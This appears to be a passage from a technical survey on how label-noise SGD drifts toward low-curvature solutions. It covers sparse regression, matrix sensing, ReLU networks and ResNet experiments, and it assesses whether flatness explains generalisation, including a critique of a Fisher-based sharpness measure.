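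Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes a smooth loss, a unique largest Hessian eigenvalue and a tiny random displacement at the start, because weights exactly on the valley would only shrink. In their 2022 experiments, a classifier trained by full-batch descent on CIFAR-10 reached 100 per cent training accuracy after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue, measured with the weights scaled to unit length, kept falling, and test accuracy rose from 69.1 to 72.0 per cent. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent, a gain that the theorem does not explain. Removing either normalisation or weight decay eliminated the effect.

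Gradient noise changes the balance, because noisy steps also lengthen the weights. Li, Wang and Yu applied the limit theorem of Li, Wang and Arora to this case in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*. If the noise has total variance s² at unit length, the angular rate settles at about √(2ηω)/s. The number of steps the drift takes is proportional to the inverse square of this rate, or about s²/(2ηω). This explains how a drift on the 1/η² time scale can produce the 1/(ηω) scaling that Li, Lyu and Arora conjectured. Without weight decay, the direction follows the same limiting motion exponentially more slowly, because the weights keep growing and the angular rate keeps falling.

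Li, Wang and Yu also proved that the distribution of directions eventually stops depending on the starting point on the valley. Their proof requires noise in every direction along the valley, which label noise does not supply, and a learning rate η no larger than a fixed multiple of ω as both vary. In typical settings, η is hundreds of times larger than ω.

Whether noise or oscillation drives the drift depends on how much weight decay can shorten the weights. With η = 0.1, ω = 0.0005 and s = 1, the noise keeps the angular rate near 0.01, so the oscillation would start only where h₁ exceeds about 200. With weaker noise, as in very large batches, the angular rate rises higher, so the oscillation starts at lower curvature.

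## Do the flatter solutions predict better on new data?

The drift lowers the trace whether or not that improves the model's predictions. But in some models, an exact fit with a low trace also has a simple structure. If the true function has the same structure, the drift moves the model toward it. The best-understood case is regression where only a few inputs are relevant.

### Sparse regression

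Li and colleagues applied their limit theorem to a regression problem with d inputs, of which at most κ matter. The prediction for an input z is the sum of the terms wⱼzⱼ, and the true coefficient vector w* has at most κ non-zero entries. The model writes each coefficient as a difference of squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and trains u and v. If every input is +1 or −1, the trace on the valley is

tr H = 4 Σⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)

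For a given coefficient wⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, and then equals |wⱼ|. The lowest trace for a given w is therefore 4 Σ|wⱼ|, or four times the ℓ1 norm of w. With Gaussian inputs, each |wⱼ| is also multiplied by a factor close to 1 that depends on the data. Minimising the ℓ1 norm among exact fits is a standard way to find sparse solutions. Li and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD recovers w* to any chosen accuracy from almost any starting weights if there are on the order of κ ln d examples, the learning rate η is small enough, and training runs for a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

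Gradient descent without noise can need far more data. Suppose κ = 10, d = 10,000 and n = 100 examples, ten true coefficients equal 1, and every uⱼ and vⱼ starts at 1. The model initially predicts 0 for every input. It can fit all 100 examples by moving each weight by about 0.0008 on average, so the gradients ∇fᵢ hardly change and the model behaves as if it were linear in its weights. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or the lazy regime.

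In this regime, gradient descent can only produce a w that is a combination of the 100 training inputs. These combinations form a 100-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space, which on average contains n/d, or 1 per cent, of the squared length of w*. Li and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs, the expected test error of the linearised model is at least (1 − n/d)‖w*‖², whatever the learning rates and the number of steps. A model that always predicts 0 has an error of ‖w*‖², so on average 100 examples remove at most 1 per cent of that error, and 5,000 at most half.

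The fit that gradient descent finds spreads coefficients of about ±0.003 over all 10,000 inputs. Their absolute values add up to about 25, compared with 10 for the truth, so a preference for a small ℓ1 norm favours the truth. Label noise produces this preference step by step. By Hofmann's identity, written in these coordinates, a step on one example with residual r multiplies the product uⱼvⱼ by

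1 − 4η²r²

Since uⱼ² + vⱼ² = √(wⱼ² + 4uⱼ²vⱼ²), the trace approaches four times the ℓ1 norm as the products shrink.

Achieving this saving in examples takes many steps. At the start, each ∇fᵢ has a squared length of 80,000, so steps on single examples are stable only for η below 0.000025. With η = 0.00001 and label errors of ±1, the products take about 23 billion steps to fall from 1 to 0.0001. A schedule that raised η as the weights shrank would need far fewer steps.

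An earlier theorem in *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) required on the order of κ² examples. The table compares the two bounds for d = 10,000, omitting constants from both and logarithmic factors from the earlier one.

| Relevant inputs κ | κ ln d | κ² | Gradient descent in the kernel regime, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 461 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 921 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

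The bounds hardly differ at κ = 10, but at κ = 100 the older one shows no improvement over gradient descent. HaoChen and colleagues also assumed that every true coefficient is 0 or 1, and used three successive learning rates and very strong label noise. For d = 10,000 and weights that start at 1, their condition requires label errors of the order of 100 million and correspondingly tiny learning rates. Their result has the advantage of specifying a learning rate schedule, whereas the limit theorem shows only that some small enough η works.

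HaoChen and colleagues also showed that isotropic noise does not give the same benefit. They proved that gradient descent with isotropic noise has no steady state when n is at most d/3, even if all true coefficients are zero. The valley in this model extends to infinity. At distance t from the origin, the weights fluctuate over a width proportional to 1/t in each of the n normal directions, but they can spread out along the valley's d − n dimensions. When d exceeds 2n, the extra room along the valley outweighs the narrowing, so the weights keep moving outward. In 2020, HaoChen and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained VGG19, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-100 images with large batches. Adding label noise improved the validation error by about 15 per cent and matched small-batch training, while the best isotropic noise improved it by about 2 per cent.

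These theorems assume that the ground truth is sparse. If thousands of inputs mattered equally, it would be wrong to prefer a small ℓ1 norm, but label noise would still move the weights toward one. The sparse problem can also be solved without label noise. HaoChen and colleagues point out that the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm directly, recovers the ground truth from a number of examples proportional to κ, up to logarithmic factors.

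### Simple curves, low-rank matrices and identical neurons

The matrix-sensing experiment of Blanc and colleagues follows the same logic. A symmetric 100 × 100 matrix has 5,050 independent entries, but one of rank 5 has only 490 degrees of freedom. The 2,500 measurements are therefore too few to determine a general matrix but more than enough for one of rank 5. Only the runs with label noise recovered the true matrix, because a low trace favours low rank.

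For a two-layer ReLU network with a single input, the trace measures how much the fitted curve bends. A hidden unit c·ReLU(wx + b) puts a kink in the curve, where the slope changes by |cw|. The unit contributes w²A + c²B to the trace, where A and B depend only on the kink's position relative to the training inputs. For a fixed kink, the smallest possible contribution is 2√(AB)·|cw|. The lowest trace for a given curve is therefore a weighted sum of its slope changes, like the weighted ℓ1 norm in sparse regression. If a curve bends up and back down between points where it could run straight, both bends add to this sum.

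Blanc and colleagues proved that if a fitted curve changes between convex and concave more often than the data require, some small change to the weights keeps the fit and lowers the regulariser. In their experiments on 12 points, ten runs with label noise gave nearly the same curve from different starting weights. These curves were shorter and simpler, but the experiment had no test points, so it did not measure whether they were also more accurate. Blanc and colleagues also write that it is unclear what "simple" should mean when the input has more than one dimension.

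*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for networks that add up the outputs of m neurons, φ(θⱼ·x), with activations such as φ(z) = z³ + z. It assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent and have unit length. At the lowest trace, all neurons give the same output on each training input.

This follows from convexity. On one example, neuron j contributes φ′(θⱼ·x)² to the trace, up to a constant factor. The second derivative of this contribution with respect to the neuron's output is 2φ‴/φ′, which is positive for the activations they consider, so splitting the target evenly among the neurons gives the smallest total. For φ(z) = z³ + z and a target of 4, two neurons that each output 2 contribute 32, while outputs of 0 and 4 contribute about 46. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that, for small enough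 η, label-noise SGD reaches this global minimum of the trace from any starting weights in about 1/(η²σ²) steps times a logarithmic factor. Their proof requires somewhat stronger conditions on the inputs and the activation than the description of the minimum does.

The result does not bound the error on new data. Every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes any part of θⱼ perpendicular to all of them, but that part still affects predictions on other inputs. Low trace also leads to opposite kinds of simplicity in different models. In sparse regression it concentrates the coefficients on a few inputs, while here it makes the neurons contribute evenly.

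### Recovery from poor solutions in ResNet-18

In 2021, Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can improve a network that fits its training data but predicts badly on new data. They prepared two starting points by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first was trained by full-batch gradient descent from random weights and had 76 per cent test accuracy. The second was trained to memorise random labels and then trained on the true ones, and had 48 per cent test accuracy.

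Damian and colleagues trained from both starting points with a batch size of 256 and cross-entropy loss, flipping each label with probability 0.2 and using no data augmentation or weight decay. The network that started at 76 per cent accuracy matched the accuracy of ordinary minibatch SGD started from random weights, and the one that started at 48 per cent came within 1 per cent of it. In both cases, test accuracy rose as the trace fell, and the correlation was strong. The regularisation also grew stronger with η, as the drift formula predicts. Runs with momentum did better still, which they attribute to the tenfold increase in λ at β = 0.9.

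The drift is hard to isolate in this experiment because flipping labels changes the loss as well as adding noise. In the two-class version, with a flip probability of 0.2, the best score for the correct class is ln 4, or about 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. A network with a cross-entropy loss of 0.0001 has a score of about 9.2, so the starting points were far from any minimum of the new loss, and the weights had to move a long way before any slow drift began. Training on smoothed labels without random flips would separate the two effects. The link between trace and accuracy is also a correlation over time within a run, and many other quantities change during the run.

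Damian and colleagues support the link with an informal bound. It limits the gap between training and test error to roughly

(C/√n) · √(R/margin)

where R is the regulariser, the margin measures how confidently the model classifies the training examples, and C depends on the size of the weights. They dropped higher-order terms to obtain it. The factor C means that a low trace guarantees little if the weights are large.

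### Label noise without a zero-loss valley

Label noise can also improve predictions in ways that don't involve a drift along the valley. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a classification problem in which each input has two parts, a signal shared by all examples of a class and random noise specific to that example. When the signal is weak, a network can fit the training labels by memorising the noise in the inputs.

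They proved that plain gradient descent can make the training loss as low as one likes, but its test error stays at 0.24 or more. Full-batch gradient descent with randomly flipped labels keeps a training loss of constant size, but its test error is at most 2e^(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, which is tiny when the input dimension d is much larger than n². Flipping a label partly undoes what the network has memorised about that example, which limits memorisation. The network learns the signal from every example, so the signal keeps growing when only a few labels flip at a time.

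The number of steps in this theorem grows as 1/η, not 1/η², and the loss never approaches zero, so the theorem describes an effect of label noise during the main phase of training. It assumes a special network with a squared ReLU activation and a fixed second layer. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the fine detail of the images. Label noise improved test accuracy, and the advantage grew as the image noise increased.

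The 2026 study of two-layer linear networks by Zhang and colleagues deals more directly with the drift. Label noise shrinks the weights until they leave the lazy regime, and then the neurons turn toward the true solution and the network converges to it. The analysis of this second phase assumes a large data set and replaces the noisy steps with plain gradient descent, so the proof shows a role for label noise only in getting the weights out of the lazy regime.

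Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, without momentum or weight decay. Flipping 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels raised test accuracy by around 1.5 per cent. The resulting networks also kept more of their accuracy when many of their weights were removed. The gain in test accuracy is much smaller than the recovery in the 2021 experiment, where the network started from a deliberately poor solution.

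### Sharpness depends on how the weights are written

Every point of the hyperbola uv = 1 gives the same function, so the drift there cannot improve any prediction. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised this as a general objection to explaining generalisation by flatness. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network against each other can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any output, so a sharp minimum can predict new data as well as a flat one.

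The objection shows that sharp solutions need not predict badly. The flattest solutions may still predict well, because one can compare functions using the flattest weights that produce each one. The weighted sum of slope changes in the ReLU curves measures sharpness this way. It depends only on the curve, and label-noise SGD moves toward the flattest weights for a curve by balancing the weights of each unit.

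Another reply is to define sharpness so that rescaling cannot change it. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how much a small change in the weights changes the model's predicted probabilities. Their measure is

tr(G⁻¹H)

A change of coordinates alters G and H in matching ways, so the trace stays the same. This argument works only if G has an inverse. In a network with the rescaling symmetry, G has no inverse because moving the weights along the symmetry doesn't change any prediction, which makes G zero in that direction.

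Ahmed and colleagues also assume that the minibatch gradient noise has covariance (η/B)G at a minimum with zero training loss. This cannot be right as written, because the gradient at given weights does not depend on the learning rate. Even the weaker assumption that the noise covariance is proportional to G fails at zero loss. Under squared loss, G equals H on the valley and is positive in directions perpendicular to it, but the minibatch noise is zero.

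Under cross-entropy, the noise shrinks faster than G as the predictions become more confident, just as it shrinks faster than the curvature. It also changes shape, because less confident examples have more weight in the noise than in G. In the limit of full confidence, the noise and G are both zero, so G⁻¹ does not exist. Ahmed and colleagues checked the assumption partway through training, and only on the diagonal entries of the two matrices. The diagonals pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, but this is weak evidence about a point of zero loss.

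Label noise under squared loss does have a covariance proportional to G, but the drift still does not lower their measure. G equals H on the valley, so if we invert G only in the normal directions, the measure equals the number of training examples at every exact fit. More generally, the drift of label-noise SGD cannot come from lowering a measure that is unchanged by rescaling, because any such measure is constant on the hyperbola uv = 1, and SGD still moves along it.

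The part of the proposal that concerns predictions has problems too. The bound on test error has the sharpness in its denominator, so it becomes weaker as the solution gets flatter, the opposite of the conclusion that the paper draws from it. In the experiments, the estimated measure was roughly 430 to 500 times the ordinary trace in all of the SGD runs with different batch sizes, so it ranked them as the trace does. Their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, after 30 passes through the data at η = 0.01, were:

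| Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Trace of H | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128,412 | 299 | 77.3% |
| 128 | 386,247 | 826 | 80.3% |
| 512 | 802,797 | 1,659 | 76.6% |

The best network fell between the flattest and the sharpest. When Ahmed and colleagues varied the learning rate instead, the highest rate gave the flattest solution and the lowest accuracy, 60.9 per cent. They attribute this to unstable training and consider the flatness measure reliable only for converged runs.

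### Flattest solutions that fail

Some of the flattest exact fits predict badly on new data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* for a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms, which let each neuron have its own threshold. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

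The trace of an exact fit is at least 2√(d + 1), or about 11.1 for d = 30. A neuron with output weight a that produces the value h on some input contributes h² + a²(d + 1) to the squared length of the output gradient, and this is at least 2√(d + 1)·|ah|. The products ah must add up to the label, which is ±1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1, which gives the bound. A network reaches this minimum if exactly one neuron responds to each training input, always with the same value, and if that neuron's weights are balanced so that h² = a²(d + 1).

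Two very different networks do this. One has four neurons, each of which responds to one combination of the first two numbers, and it classifies every possible input correctly. The other has a separate neuron for each training example, with a threshold so high that the neuron responds only to that example, so the network outputs 0 on every input it has not seen. With 100 examples and d = 30, it is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion inputs. The trace can't be used to distinguish the two networks because it depends only on the training inputs.

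The two networks do differ in the size of their weights. One measure that rescaling does not change is the length of each neuron's input weights times the size of its output weight, summed over all neurons. This sum is about 2.8 for the four-neuron network and about 270 for the memorising one. An explicit penalty on the weights would therefore favour the correct solution, in line with the factor C in the bound of Damian and colleagues.

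Without bias terms, the network can no longer memorise in this way once there are many more than 2d examples. For any input x, a neuron without a threshold responds to exactly one of x and −x, or to neither, so it cannot single out one example among many random ones. Wen and colleagues proved that all the flattest exact fits then have a small sum of weight products. The test error of these fits is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods need on the order of d² examples for this task, so a low trace gives an advantage over them.

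They extended the comparison to networks with simplified normalisation layers and trained each type with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes its gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights. With batches of one example, a small learning rate and a small uphill step, SAM steers training toward minima with a low Hessian trace, as label noise does.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest fits predict well? | Did SAM find a fit that predicts well? |
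|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The proof for batch normalisation requires a training set with a special structure, although the experiment worked without it. The last row is the hardest to explain by flatness alone. Training found a solution that predicts well on new data although equally flat solutions that predict badly existed, so something other than the trace determined which one it reached. Wen and colleagues do not identify it. For label-noise SGD, the limiting flow stops wherever the trace has reached its minimum, so which of the equally flat solutions it reaches would depend on the path the weights take.

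### Comparisons across trained networks

The evidence from real networks has shifted over time. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation, in which measures of sharpness predicted best. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested sharpness mainly in transformers, including versions of the measure that rescaling does not affect, and found that it did not correlate well with test error. Sharpness instead correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which were sometimes associated with better generalisation and sometimes with worse. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on data that differed from the training data.

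A sharpness measure can predict accuracy on new data well in one collection of networks and badly in another. If the networks in a comparison differ mainly in batch size, sharpness and accuracy may both depend on batch size without either causing the other. Such comparisons also include networks from different valleys of the loss, whereas the drift changes sharpness within a single valley.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that minima found by training on a large data set look sharp when measured on a smaller one, yet generalise better than the flat minima found by training on the smaller set. The paper attributes this to flat regions taking up much more of the weight space than sharp ones, which makes training on few examples unlikely to find the sharp minima that predict better.

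A network that fits 50,000 examples exactly also fits any 5,000 of them, so it lies in a zero-loss valley of the smaller data set. If the network is sharp when measured on those 5,000 examples, continuing label-noise SGD on them alone will tend to move it toward flatter fits, and the network may lose accuracy on new data along the way.
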